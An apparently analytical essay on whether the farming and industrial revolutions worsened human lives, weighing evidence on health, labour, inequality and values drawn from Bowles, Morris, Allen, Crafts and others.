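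With this kind of accounting, Bowles estimated an average of 1,041 kcal per hour for farming and 1,662 for foraging. To get 10,000 kcal a day, the members of a household would have to work a combined 9.6 hours as farmers or 6.0 hours as foragers. Farming also carried more risk. A forager who has a bad day can eat a neighbor's catch, but a drought can ruin a whole village's harvest. Farmers must also wait months for the food their work produces. After adjusting for risk and delay, Bowles estimated that farming returned 58% as much per hour as foraging.

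Most of the known biases in Bowles's data make farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and improved crops. Modern einkorn wheat, for example, is 76% edible, compared with 46% for the wild plant. Recent foragers live mostly on land that farmers did not want. Scarce land could have had the opposite effect by lowering the figures for recent farmers, so Bowles raised them by about 8%. The main weakness is that the foraging average comes from a few cases that differ widely. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance is below 0.5% by one statistical test and just under 8% by another. The figures are good evidence against the idea that people took up farming because it was easier, but the estimated ratio could be far from the true one.

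Other measures of workload give conflicting results. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (2012) found that people in traditional farming societies burn more energy than Hadza foragers, which suggests heavier work. But according to lecture slides from the University of Utah, osteoarthritis, which can come from years of hard labor, is more common in foragers' skeletons. Either the farmers worked less or they died before their joints wore out. According to the slides, lighter work is the more likely explanation, because skeletons became more slender over the same period.

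### Violence and rulers

It is even harder to tell whether life became more violent. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* (2022) describes armed conflict and social hierarchy as increasing with each period after farming began, and stored grain gave raiders something to steal. But Equitable Growth points out that farmers stay in one place. People who must live next to each other for decades have a reason to keep the peace that strangers who meet once do not. Neither argument settles much without good counts of killings from before and after farming began.

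The loss of freedom from rulers is clearer, though it came late. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025) dates the start of farming in Mesopotamia to about 8500 BC, more than 5,000 years before the first kings whose names survive. The first farmers had probably never heard of a king, but the grain they stored was the kind of wealth that later made kings possible. By current values, living under a ruler who could take people's food or children was a serious loss.

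### Who lost, and for how long

*Infant and childhood morbidity and mortality risks in archaeological populations* (Goodman and Armelagos, 1989) reports that when past societies changed how they got their food, infants and children seem to have been at greater risk than anyone else. The rich often escaped these risks. Royal skeletons from Greek tombs at Mycenae, from about 1500 BC, are two or three inches taller than those of commoners and have an average of one bad or missing tooth, compared with six for commoners. Among Chilean mummies from about AD 1000, the elite had a quarter as many bone lesions from disease as commoners.

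Estimates of how long the loss lasted differ by region and by measure. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery, based on 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. Along the Nile, enamel defects rose from about 40% of people to 70% when farming began. The rate was back to about 40% by 1720–1550 BC at Kerma, but Kerma is in Nubia, far upstream from some of the earlier sites, so the drop may reflect a difference between places rather than a recovery over time. Marciniak and colleagues found that after the Neolithic people grew steadily taller relative to the height predicted from their genes, gaining 3.27 cm by the Iron Age. That recovery is even less certain than the original fall, because the gap between Neolithic people and all later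 groups shrinks to 0.38 cm when the broader measures of ancestry are included.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that the median person's health and welfare probably declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Skeletal evidence does not show a steady decline over that whole period, and in some regions it suggests that health recovered well before the period ended. But even in the more favorable European evidence, recovery took 6,000 years, or about 240 generations, too late to help the people who lived in the meantime.

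### How farming spread anyway

A forager family could start planting without giving up foraging. Suppose that the family's first hour of foraging each day brings in 2,500 kcal, the second 1,700 and the third only 800, because the best food nearby is gone by then. Foraging therefore averages about 1,670 kcal per hour. If an hour of gardening yields 1,000 kcal, the family gains 200 kcal a day by gardening instead of foraging for the third hour, even though gardening yields well below the foraging average.

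Bowles finds this explanation of the first step convincing, and it is consistent with farming having started slowly. About 14,000 years ago, people at Jeftelik in western Syria cut wild cereals with sickles, but this was only a small part of their plant gathering, according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* (2026). Domesticating rice in China took as long as 5,000 years.

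The same arithmetic counts against full-time farming. A family that already gets most of its food from crops forages only for the best wild foods, and any new field it clears will be farther away or less fertile than the old ones. Each further step toward farming therefore looks worse than the last. Something other than an easier living must have pushed people to farm full-time, and Bowles suggests population growth and war.

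Farming women could have children closer together than foragers could, and small differences in growth add up. A group that grows by 0.3% a year is 20 times as large after 1,000 years. Biologists measure fitness by surviving descendants, so the farmers were fitter in this sense even if they were short and sick. The title of Lambert's 2009 review, *Health versus fitness*, refers to this contrast.

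Population growth then made it harder to return to foraging. When more people hunt and gather on the same land, each hour of foraging brings in less, whereas farmers with spare land can clear another field for about the same return. *Spread of the cycles* (2024) describes a critical population density above which people do better by growing some food. At first, density could rise above that level or fall back below it, and some groups did return to foraging. But once a valley's population had grown to many times what wild food could support, its people could not go back unless most of them left or died.

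Finally, farmers greatly outnumbered their forager neighbors and took their land. Bowles points out that herds and stored grain attract thieves, so farmers had a reason to invest in weapons, which they could also use to attack. The remaining foragers moved away, died, married into farming communities or took up farming.

Invasion was one of several routes to farming, and how often farmers displaced foragers varied by region. In Europe, most of the farming population's ancestry came from immigrants. In northern China, the people already living there appear to have become the farmers (*Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers*, 2026). In the eastern Colombian Andes, Sirak, Delgado and colleagues report in *Subsistence transition preceded population turnover in the eastern Colombian Andes* (2026) that the way people got their food changed before newcomers replaced the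 population.

### Whether it was a mistake

Assadi replied to Diamond that farming could not be a mistake if nobody chose it for humanity. With stone-age technology, people in China, Mexico and the Near East could not have agreed on whether to plant crops. Diamond's own account supports Assadi, since the bands that first planted crops could not foresee the harm and the bands that refused lost their land.

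The claim is less certain for a single band. Some bands could choose, as the groups that went back to foraging did, and a band can choose badly. If a band took up crops when it could have limited its births, and its great-grandchildren were hungrier as a result, that was arguably a mistake. But refusing would have protected those great-grandchildren only if the neighbors refused too. Otherwise they would have faced a larger farming population and had nowhere to go. Dafoe says technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

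Isolated islanders would have had more of a choice. With no rivals within reach, they could keep foraging as long as they kept their numbers down, so if they took up farming and became sicker, Diamond's word "mistake" would fit. But most foragers had neighbors. Places such as northern China, where local people became farmers, are harder to classify, because pressure to produce more food can come from a band's own population growth as well as from invaders.

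Farming could have made people's lives worse even if nobody made a mistake in adopting it. A farmer with bad teeth who had lost a child was just as badly off whether or not anyone had planned it.

### Farming against four baselines

Most early farmers probably had worse health and a duller diet than the foragers before them, and may have worked harder for their food. Their descendants also had rulers. By the values most people hold today, these changes made life worse, but it is less clear that they made it far worse. Losing a few centimeters of height is a modest loss. Living under a king who could enslave his subjects was a much larger one, but farming did not lead to this everywhere or immediately.

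Early farming gave people much worse lives than it could have. Farmers who knew what doctors know today could have lived much better on the same land by growing a wider mix of crops, keeping their animals away from their drinking water and having fewer children. Nobody was to blame for this, because no early farmer knew about germs, and a village that limited its births would still have had to worry about a neighboring village that did not.

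Hardly anyone would say that human extinction would have been better than farming. Anyone who thinks the average early farmer's life was not worth living has to explain why a forager's was, since foragers also lost many of their children and often died young.

People disagree most about the comparison with a world that never took up farming, because almost none of the farmers who ever lived would have existed in it. If farmland supports 100 times as many people as hunting land, as Diamond's figures imply, then on the total view farming was an improvement unless the average farmer's life was worth less than a hundredth of a forager's. A critical-level view can reverse that conclusion. Suppose a forager's wellbeing is 10, a farmer's is 4 and the critical level is 5. One forager then adds 5 to the total, while the 100 farmers who could live on the same land subtract 100. Someone who cares only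 about how well people live, not how many there are, would also prefer foraging, at least over the first few thousand years. A longer comparison has to include vaccines and anesthetics, which foragers would probably never have invented.

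## How values changed from foraging to farming to fossil fuels

Many people who lived under kings would have denied losing anything by it. In 1982 the British archaeologist Ian Morris was working on a dig in Assiros, a farming village in northern Greece, when an old man came by on a donkey. His wife walked beside him, bent under a bulging sack. One of the students asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. People back in Birmingham would have thought him selfish, but the arrangement was so natural in Assiros that he seemed to find the question simple-minded.

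Morris tried to explain both reactions by how people get their energy (*Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris 2015). People have lived by gathering and hunting wild food, by raising domesticated plants and animals, and by burning coal, oil and gas. He argued that each source of energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards certain values. If this is right, a transformative technology changes both how people live and the standard by which their descendants judge the result.

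### Morris's ratings

Morris compares the ages by rating how people in each generally felt about political rank, differences in wealth, men's power over women, and violence.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Wealth hierarchy | Bad | Good | Middling |
| Gender hierarchy | Middling | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Middling | Middling to bad | Bad |

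Morris chose these broad averages by judgment rather than calculation. He knows individual societies differ, but thinks the scheme covers more than 95% of all the people who have ever lived. Farmers are the only group that rates any kind of hierarchy as good. Fossil-fuel users dislike political hierarchy, as foragers do, but their view of wealth hierarchy is midway between those of foragers and farmers.

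The evidence is much better for fossil-fuel societies than for foragers or farmers, because pollsters can ask living people what they think. In one set of international surveys, 81% of respondents said that gender equality was important, ranging from 60% in India to 98% in Britain. Almost all the surviving texts from farming societies come from a small, mostly male elite, and even in classical Athens perhaps one person in ten could read. Historians know about peasants' opinions largely from anthropologists who visited villages in the twentieth century. The forager ratings also depend on recent visits, to peoples who had long been in contact with farmers.

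Under the working definition in John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a group values something if its members tend to act in favor of it, say they approve of it, and punish people who go against it. This is broader than valuing something for its own sake. A peasant who bows to his landlord may believe in rank or may only want to avoid a beating, and an observer would have trouble telling which.

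### From energy to values

The argument starts with how much energy societies capture. According to IEET, the most successful foraging societies captured about 5,000 kcal per person per day, counting fuel as well as food. The most successful farming societies reached about 30,000, and Western industrial societies averaged over 230,000 by the 1970s. More energy supports larger, denser populations, which need new ways of organizing themselves. People try out different arrangements and different ideas of right and wrong to go with them. When a society's ideas work well, it grows, conquers its neighbors or attracts imitators. In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris compares this process to the evolution of rabbits, which can become faster without knowing anything about DNA.

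Foragers have to keep moving, so they cannot own much. A hunter who kills a large animal has no way to store the meat, so his best insurance is to share it with people who may return the favor. If he starts giving orders, the others laugh at him, and if that fails they can shun him or leave. Morris says that nobody could run a court like Louis XIV's in the Kalahari. Bands that share and reject bosses do better than bands that don't, and in time their members come to think that fairness means treating everyone alike.

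Farming societies needed irrigation canals, roads, harbors and armies. People tried many ways of organizing these, but top-down rule usually prevailed, and fairness came to mean treating people according to their station. Under what Morris calls the Old Deal, rulers commanded and protected, subjects obeyed, and the gods were believed to approve. Morris points out that the reasoning was circular, since rulers were supposedly rich because the gods loved them, and their riches were the proof of that love. Large projects also needed more workers than anyone could hire, because families with enough land preferred to work their own, so the powerful forced people to work. In classical Athens as many as one person in three was a slave, and Aristotle taught that some people were slaves by nature.

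Morris explains farmers' views of women in a similar way. The average number of live births per woman rose from a little over four among foragers to nearly seven in intensive farming, so most women spent their adult lives pregnant or looking after small children. Farming also brought more household work, since grain needs threshing and grinding and a permanent house needs cleaning. Farmers had land to leave to their children, which gave men a strong reason to care who the father was. Forager wives could leave a violent husband fairly easily. Peasant women typically married at about 15, to men of about 30 who had just inherited, and families guarded their virginity fiercely.

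Industrialization then reversed many of these pressures. Machines made muscle less important, birth rates fell, and firms did better when they could hire from the whole population and sell to it. Firms also needed investors who expected a reward, which is why Morris rates modern tolerance of wealth inequality as middling. He estimates that industrial societies work best with moderate inequality, well below the farming average.

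Mobility explains very well why foragers own little, but it is less clear why energy should lead to godlike kings rather than elected councils, and on this Morris mostly reports which arrangement won. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, argues that social organization caused the changes in values that Morris attributes to energy. His example is trading cities such as Athens and Venice, which Morris treats as farming societies that gained extra energy through trade and so acquired some modern values early. Ranalli questions how importing spices could make people more egalitarian. He finds it more plausible that these values came from merchants' need for predictable laws and room for initiative, however much energy they used.

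Ranalli also disputes Morris's claim that forced labor was "functionally necessary" to farming societies. He says slavery was not universal, and that if extra farmhands added little to the harvest, landowners had a reason to use fewer of them. He further objects that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors came to rule farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia. Those rulers valued rank and fighting much more than the people they taxed did, so a single rating for "farmers" averages two groups that may have disagreed.

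### One village, three verdicts

A tenant farmer in a medieval kingdom might give a third of his harvest to a lord, take off his hat when the lord rides past, and promise his 15-year-old daughter to a man of 30 who is about to inherit a field. He would think all of this is right. In his view, the lord deserves rent and respect for keeping bandits away and opening his barn in a bad year, and the marriage will give the girl a house and enough to eat.

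A forager would despise the lord for keeping a full barn while his neighbors were hungry, because refusing to share is one of the worst things a forager can do. She would wonder why nobody made fun of him and why the farmer didn't leave. But she would not be very shocked that the farmer's cousin had killed a man in a feud, since quarrels in her own band sometimes ended in killing.

A reader today would agree with her about the hat and feel even more strongly about the daughter. The reader would side with the farmer on the feud, but would prefer a trial and prison to having the lord hang the killer, as the farmer wants. The reader might not mind the lord's full barn if he had earned it and paid his taxes. The farmer would probably think the forager a vagrant and the reader a negligent parent for letting a grown daughter live alone in a city.

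Reflection might bring the farmer's and the forager's values closer together, because some of the farmer's values depend on factual beliefs. He honors the king partly because he thinks the gods chose the king, and he might stop if he learned that harvests were just as good under kings the gods were said to hate. He would still want protection from bandits, but he would need a lord for that only until someone else could provide it.

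### The plough and attitudes to women

Farming societies divided work between men and women in different ways. Morris notes that in parts of Africa where land was plentiful, people farmed with hoes, and women worked in the fields alongside men. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1970 that the plough changed this. Steering a plough and controlling the animal that pulls it takes a strong upper body, and it is hard to do while watching a toddler. Men therefore took over the fields in plough societies, women worked at home, and people came to believe that women belonged there.

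In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether traditional plough use is linked to gender roles today. They used ethnographic records to identify peoples who traditionally used the plough, worked out where their descendants live now, and compared the results with modern surveys and employment figures. Women's employment varies enormously between countries; in 2000, fewer than a fifth of working-age women were in the labor force in Pakistan, compared with about nine in ten in Burundi. Where more people descended from plough users, fewer women had jobs outside the home, ran businesses or held political office, and people were more likely to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. The same pattern appeared between districts within a country and between ethnic groups within a district.

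Peoples who already thought women belonged at home might have been more likely to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn used the fact that ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Which of these crops grow well depends largely on soil and climate, which attitudes to women don't affect. Descendants of people from areas suited to wheat still had less equal attitudes. This is good evidence that the plough influenced those attitudes, as long as the crops affected them only through the plough. But wheat also stores well and is easy to tax, which could have encouraged hierarchy of every kind.

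The study also looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, comparing people who grew up in the same country with the same laws and job market. Those whose ancestors used the plough had less equal views about men and women, although most of them have presumably never used one themselves.

This study measures opinions directly, unlike most evidence about the distant past, although they are the opinions of people alive now. It supports Morris's general idea that the way people get their food shapes what they think is right. But it explains a difference among farmers, which his ratings average out. It also suggests that values can last for several generations after people stop doing the work that produced them. Selection for useful values must be slow or weak if people in New York still hold views that suited the way their great-grandparents farmed.

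### House sizes and wealth

Archaeologists have evidence about wealth from the period itself. They measure the floor area of the houses in a settlement and calculate a Gini coefficient, a number that is 0 if every household has the same amount and approaches 1 if one household has everything. Ten houses of 30 square meters each give a Gini of 0. If nine of the houses have 20 square meters and the tenth has 120, the total area is the same but the Gini is 0.30.

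In *Greater Post-Neolithic Wealth Disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (2017), Timothy Kohler and colleagues estimated wealth inequality at about 60 sites. The typical Gini was about 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale gardeners and 0.35 for full farming societies. Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, summarizes this and related work as showing that inequality grew with farming, and grew fastest once land became scarcer than labor. Inequality also grew more in Eurasia than in the Americas, which lacked large draft animals. A family with oxen can work far more land than a family with hoes, and so can become richer.

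In 2025 a much larger project published results from roughly 50,000 houses at more than 1,000 sites around the world. Kohler and colleagues again found that inequality tended to rise as settlements grew and land ran short. Using the same data, Gary Feinman and colleagues emphasized how much inequality varied among places of similar size. Some large settlements stayed fairly equal for centuries, which Feinman's team attributed partly to how people governed themselves.

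The averages are consistent with the direction of Morris's wealth ratings. His estimates of 0.25 for foragers and 0.48 for farmers are not based on house sizes, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Floor area is also an imperfect measure of wealth, because a big house may belong to a big family and a rich herder may live in a tent.

House sizes don't record what people thought about inequality. In the village with one large house, the Gini would be 0.30 whether the nine other families admired its owner or resented him. *The mismeasure of human history*, an essay from the Stone Centre, similarly objects that research on farming and inequality deals with wealth "in a highly abstract sense" and leaves aside both questions of value and most of how wealth becomes power over other people. House sizes are still some evidence about values, because people who strongly objected to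 inequality would probably have put up with less of it. But they are more reliable evidence of how much inequality people lived with than of whether they approved of it.

### Unequal foragers and egalitarian cities

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the sequence from equal bands to unequal farming states. In *How to change the course of human history*, an essay in Eurozine, they name Morris among the writers who keep looking for the origin of inequality, a search they think rests on a false picture of the past. They argue that people did not spend most of their history in tiny bands and that the first cities were often "robustly egalitarian". They made the case at length in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021).

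They cite the foragers at Sungir in Russia, who about 34,000 years ago buried some of their dead with thousands of beads carved from mammoth ivory. In the nineteenth century the Cheyenne lived for most of the year in small bands without chiefs. For a few weeks each autumn they gathered to hunt bison and appointed leaders, whose police could whip people who broke the rules of the hunt. Few signs of great institutional inequality survive at Uruk in Mesopotamia, the cities of the Indus Valley, Teotihuacan in Mexico, or several settlements in Ukraine that had more than 10,000 residents around 3500 BC.

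Morris accepts nearly all of these facts but denies that they refute him. Foragers who find a rich and reliable source of food, such as a river crossing where reindeer pass every year, tend to settle beside it and keep others away. They can then build up wealth that wandering foragers cannot, so his reasoning predicts inequality among them. The Cheyenne had chiefs when a large hunt needed coordination and dropped them when it didn't. He says that nobody knows why a few of the cities managed without palaces, but that the vast majority had rich and powerful rulers.

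Morris's main complaint is about Graeber and Wengrow's method. They never say how many exceptions it would take to disprove the standard account, which implies that farming societies should generally be more unequal than foraging ones, and large cities generally more hierarchical than small ones. Their examples don't refute Morris's position as a claim about averages, and the house sizes support it. His claim that farmers needed hierarchy is harder to defend, because a city of 10,000 people with no sign of a king suggests that other arrangements could work, at least for a while.

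It is harder to say whether they could last. Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, had about 15,000 people at its height and was empty by 1400. Graeber and Wengrow think that its inhabitants left to escape violent rulers and that their descendants designed institutions to stop such rulers from returning. Morris answers that societies usually rebuild their hierarchies within a few centuries of a collapse, and he suspects that North Americans would have done the same. European conquest and disease ended these institutions before it became clear whether they would last.

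The early Near East also does not fit a simple version of Morris's theory well. He reports that domesticated plants took about 3,000 years, from 9500 to 6500 BC, to rise from under 20% to over 80% of the plant remains there, and that there is little sign of institutionalized inequality before about 5500 BC. What he calls farming values, including belief in rank, therefore seem to belong to crowded farming societies that were short of land, rather than to result from farming alone.

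### Useful values and true ones

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected to Morris on different grounds. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (Korsgaard 2015), a reply printed in Morris's book, she distinguishes the values a society holds from those it ought to hold. She suggests that when farming let some people amass property and power, ideologies arose that distorted people's moral views, and that science and mass literacy are only now helping people recover. On this account, slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even if every Athenian approved of it.

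Morris thinks the distinction is empty. He argues that evolution gave all humans a few broad concerns, such as fairness and love, and that each society fills in the details to suit its source of energy. He finds it odd to ask what people would value if they did not have to obtain energy. He also thinks Korsgaard's account insults farmers, who were shrewd and unlikely to have been fooled by priests and kings for ten thousand years. Eighteenth-century European reformers who visited the countryside expected complaints about inequality, but often found that peasants thought it right for a few to be rich and the rest poor. Even rebels usually wanted a better king rather than an end to monarchy.

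This is a reasonable answer to the idea that farmers secretly thought like modern democrats, but it is weaker as evidence of sincere approval, because people had good reasons to hide their opinions. In his interview, Morris describes landowners' offer to poor people as "come and work for me, or I will break your legs." Accepting such an offer does not show that a person thinks it fair. Rebels who blamed the king's ministers may have done so because blaming the king was more dangerous.

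His reply also doesn't answer Korsgaard's main point, which is that explaining why a belief spread does not settle whether it is true. Arithmetic may have spread because merchants who could add did better than those who couldn't, but that isn't what makes it true. Ranalli makes a similar point about fairness. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that just rules are the ones people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would have. Morris argues that people choosing this way for a farming society would pick hierarchy. Ranalli answers that Morris confuses the society most likely to outcompete others with the one a person would want to live in. Rome lasted for centuries, but someone who might have been a slave there could well have preferred to live among the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect.

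According to Pitetti's (2017) review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford, who also replied in the book, accused Morris of assuming that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. Seaford argued that this assumption makes the ideals of modern capitalism look like laws of nature, and he found Morris's argument "closer to the ideas of our ruling class" than to what the present age needs. Morris dismissed the charge and said that common sense leads people to adopt what works. Pitetti, who sides with Seaford, notes that Morris first defines common sense as the ability to learn from experience and later equates it with accepting markets and wage labor.

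That is a fair criticism of the word, but competition is much older than capitalism, since farmers were taking land from foragers thousands of years earlier. Seaford's criticism is stronger if it is aimed at the inference from "this value helped a society win" to "people had good reason to hold it". A society can win because it arms more men, and its beliefs about women or slaves may then spread even though they didn't help it win.

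Pitetti also retells a story that Morris uses as evidence. On a research trip to Kenya, Morris and his companion meant to do their own chores, to avoid behaving like colonial anthropologists, but they couldn't manage and paid local women to fetch water and cook. Morris concluded that life in a farming society had obliged him to accept its values. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same global economy as England, and that the trip only made visible an inequality that Morris already relied on at home. On either reading, the story describes what Morris did and gives no sign that he came to think it right for some people to be servants.

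### Whether today's values will last

If Morris is right, people today believe in democracy and equality of the sexes largely because those beliefs suit societies that run on fossil fuels. He expects that these values will stop being helpful "at some point fairly soon" and that people will then replace them with a fourth set. He thinks that no system of values works in every age, and that philosophers therefore can't prevent this change by finding a perfect one.

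How much of this to accept depends on why modern values spread. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Morris for 80,000 Hours, suggested that fossil fuels gave people the leisure to think about morality and the money to act on their conclusions. Morris replied that this was the same theory as his, because energy is still the ultimate cause, and that nobody can yet tell whether people became egalitarian because they had time to think or because egalitarian societies beat their rivals. If the first explanation is right, people may stay egalitarian in any society that remains rich, but the second implies that egalitarian values are in danger as soon as some other kind of society starts to win.

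Robin Hanson argues in *Forage vs Farm Future*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that farming required strong social pressure to make people behave in ways that did not come naturally, and that this pressure works best on the poor. As people get richer, they drift back toward the habits of foragers, which would explain why foragers and people today get the same rating for political hierarchy in Morris's table. Hanson expects the drift to continue as long as incomes rise. But if competition goes on long enough, he thinks it will favor something closer to the farmers' self-control and self-sacrifice. His example is a future economy of human minds emulated on computers, where religious minds might more readily accept being deleted when a better version of themselves came along.

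Ranalli sees no reason why values should change just because a society changes its fuel. A country that replaced its coal plants with reactors or solar panels could keep its schools, courts and elections, and its people could still object to hierarchy and violence. He thinks social organization matters more than the energy source, and that people's political choices help shape that organization. This view is more convincing than a forecast based on energy alone. It also implies that liberal values could lose support even while energy stays abundant, if societies no longer gained much from having free and educated citizens.

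The new values need not be worse by current standards. In Morris's ratings, tolerance of violence fell at both transitions, and a reader today would welcome a third fall, but not a return to farmers' acceptance of hierarchy. Such a return would probably be gradual, since the descendants of plough farmers have kept some of their ancestors' opinions long after leaving the land. For generations after equality stopped bringing practical benefits, people might still teach their children that everyone is equal.

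## What the industrial revolution shows

Industrialization is the strongest counterexample to the idea that transformative technology leaves people worse off. A child born in Britain today can expect to live about twice as long as one born in 1840, will almost certainly learn to read, and will be able to vote. But few of the first factory workers lived to see such gains, and historians still disagree about how badly they fared.

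### Pay in the early decades

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were getting rich from their workers' misery. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) argues that he was largely right about the preceding decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. A worker whose pay bought 100 baskets of goods in 1780 could have bought 112 in 1840 and 250 in 1900.

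Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. Mills and machines were so profitable that owners wanted many more than they could pay for. Workers saved little, so the money had to come from people with property. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and wages began to keep up with output once the country had built enough machinery. On this account, the profits behind the inequality that Engels described financed the later growth, but many of the workers whose wages had lagged behind output died before wages rose.

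*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Nicholas Crafts, 2020) repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output and found a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and real earnings by about 12%. Crafts also distinguishes what a wage can buy from what it costs the employer. If a mill pays a woman 10 shillings a week and the price of cloth halves, the mill must sell twice as much cloth to cover her pay, but she is hardly better off if she spends it mostly on bread. The prices of British exports such as cotton cloth fell quickly. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages roughly kept pace with output, and labor's share of national income rose from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, while the share going to landowners fell.

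If Crafts is right, workers gained little mainly because the economy was still growing slowly. But population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, and Crafts estimates that this increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy. Industrialization may therefore have left workers better off than they would have been without it. However, industrialization probably caused some of the population growth. The Independent's *Revealed* reports research by the economic historian Jane Humphries suggesting that industrial work let young people marry earlier and have larger families.

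Other estimates of pay are more favorable. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, used the earnings of people hired by the year rather than by the day, and Crafts reports that their later figures imply a 35% rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840. Part of the long-run growth they found came from a longer working year, which they estimate grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. If a laborer's daily wage stays the same and he works 300 days a year instead of 250, his income rises by 20%, but he loses 50 days off. Whether he is better off depends on what he would have done with those days and whether he had a choice.

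Some workers lost badly on any estimate. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but by about 1795 machines had reduced that to 300 hours. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and for about twenty years handloom weavers did very well, reportedly earning 40 shillings for a four-day week. Then factories began to install power looms. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the weavers' average weekly wage fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. Prices did not fall nearly enough to make up for this. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800, but only 103 pounds by 1818–25. Few weavers could switch to factory weaving, which employed just 11,000 people in 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers.

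### Heights, cities and child labor

British men may also have become shorter. *Nutritional status and physical growth in Britain, 1750–1980* (Floud, 1990) found that average male height rose for men born up to the late 1820s, then fell for those born between the 1830s and the early 1850s. Average height did not recover until the generation born around 1900. *Optimists or pessimists?* (Cinnirella, 2008) found that nutrition declined for longer, through most of the period from 1740 to 1865.

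Much of the evidence about height in this period comes from soldiers, and Britain's were volunteers. If factories start to pay well, healthy young men have less reason to enlist, and the average recruit becomes shorter even if the population doesn't. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz make this objection in the World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015). They note that heights did not fall in any of the five countries with conscription that they examined, and that French conscripts grew taller throughout the nineteenth century. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the British decline, but it doesn't rule one out, because France industrialized more slowly and had fewer crowded factory towns.

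Those towns were dangerous for children. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) reports that in Liverpool between 1838 and 1844, 236 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, and 301 of every 1,000 who survived that year died before turning five. Together, these rates mean that nearly half of Liverpool's children died before turning five, compared with about one in six in a rural part of Devon by the same calculation. Liverpool's registers missed some births, so the true rate there was probably a little lower.

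It is less clear that industry made city life deadlier. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and blamed rapid growth and negligent town governments. Davenport objects that their evidence for a fall in life expectancy in the 1830s comes from Glasgow alone. She found that deaths among children aged one to four also rose in rural parishes, and suspects a more virulent form of scarlet fever. Cities had been even deadlier before the factories. In London in the mid-1700s, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year. National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, despite rapid urban growth, but then barely changed for fifty years, even though the country was becoming much richer and could have built sewers sooner.

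Children also went to work younger. Humphries studied the memoirs of 617 working-class men who lived through the industrial revolution. About a third of working-class boys who turned eight between 1791 and 1850 were already at work, The Independent reports, compared with less than a fifth in earlier generations. Humphries explains in VoxEU that many children started work because their father had died, left or earned too little, and that they gave their pay to their mothers to feed younger siblings. Employers were most likely to beat pauper apprentices, whom the authorities had sent to work without pay and who had no parents nearby to object. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) matched cotton factories' records of individual children with the 1851 census and found that the census under-reported child labor.

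Defenders of the factories replied that the work was easy. As Carolyn Tuttle recounts, the historian Ivy Pinchbeck argued that hours and conditions had been just as bad in the older home industries. Children had always worked on farms, too. But the number of very young workers rose, which counts against the idea that industry merely continued an old practice.

### The later gains

From the 1840s onward, British workers made large gains in pay, and gains in health, education and political rights followed.

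| | Around 1840 | Around 1900 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (England and Wales) | 41 | 47 | 81 |
| Grooms who could sign their names | About two thirds | 97% | Nearly all |
| Brides who could sign their names | About half | 97% | Nearly all |
| Men with a vote in national elections | About one in five | About three in five | Nearly all |
| Women with a vote in national elections | None | None | Nearly all |

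Output per person in Britain is now about ten times as high as in 1840. The gains also spread beyond Britain, and world life expectancy rose from about 30 in 1800 to over 70 today. Child deaths fell too, which is an enormous improvement by almost any set of values.

### Cotton and slavery

British wage statistics leave out many of the people whose work supplied the mills. By the 1820s enslaved people in the American South grew most of the cotton that British workers spun.

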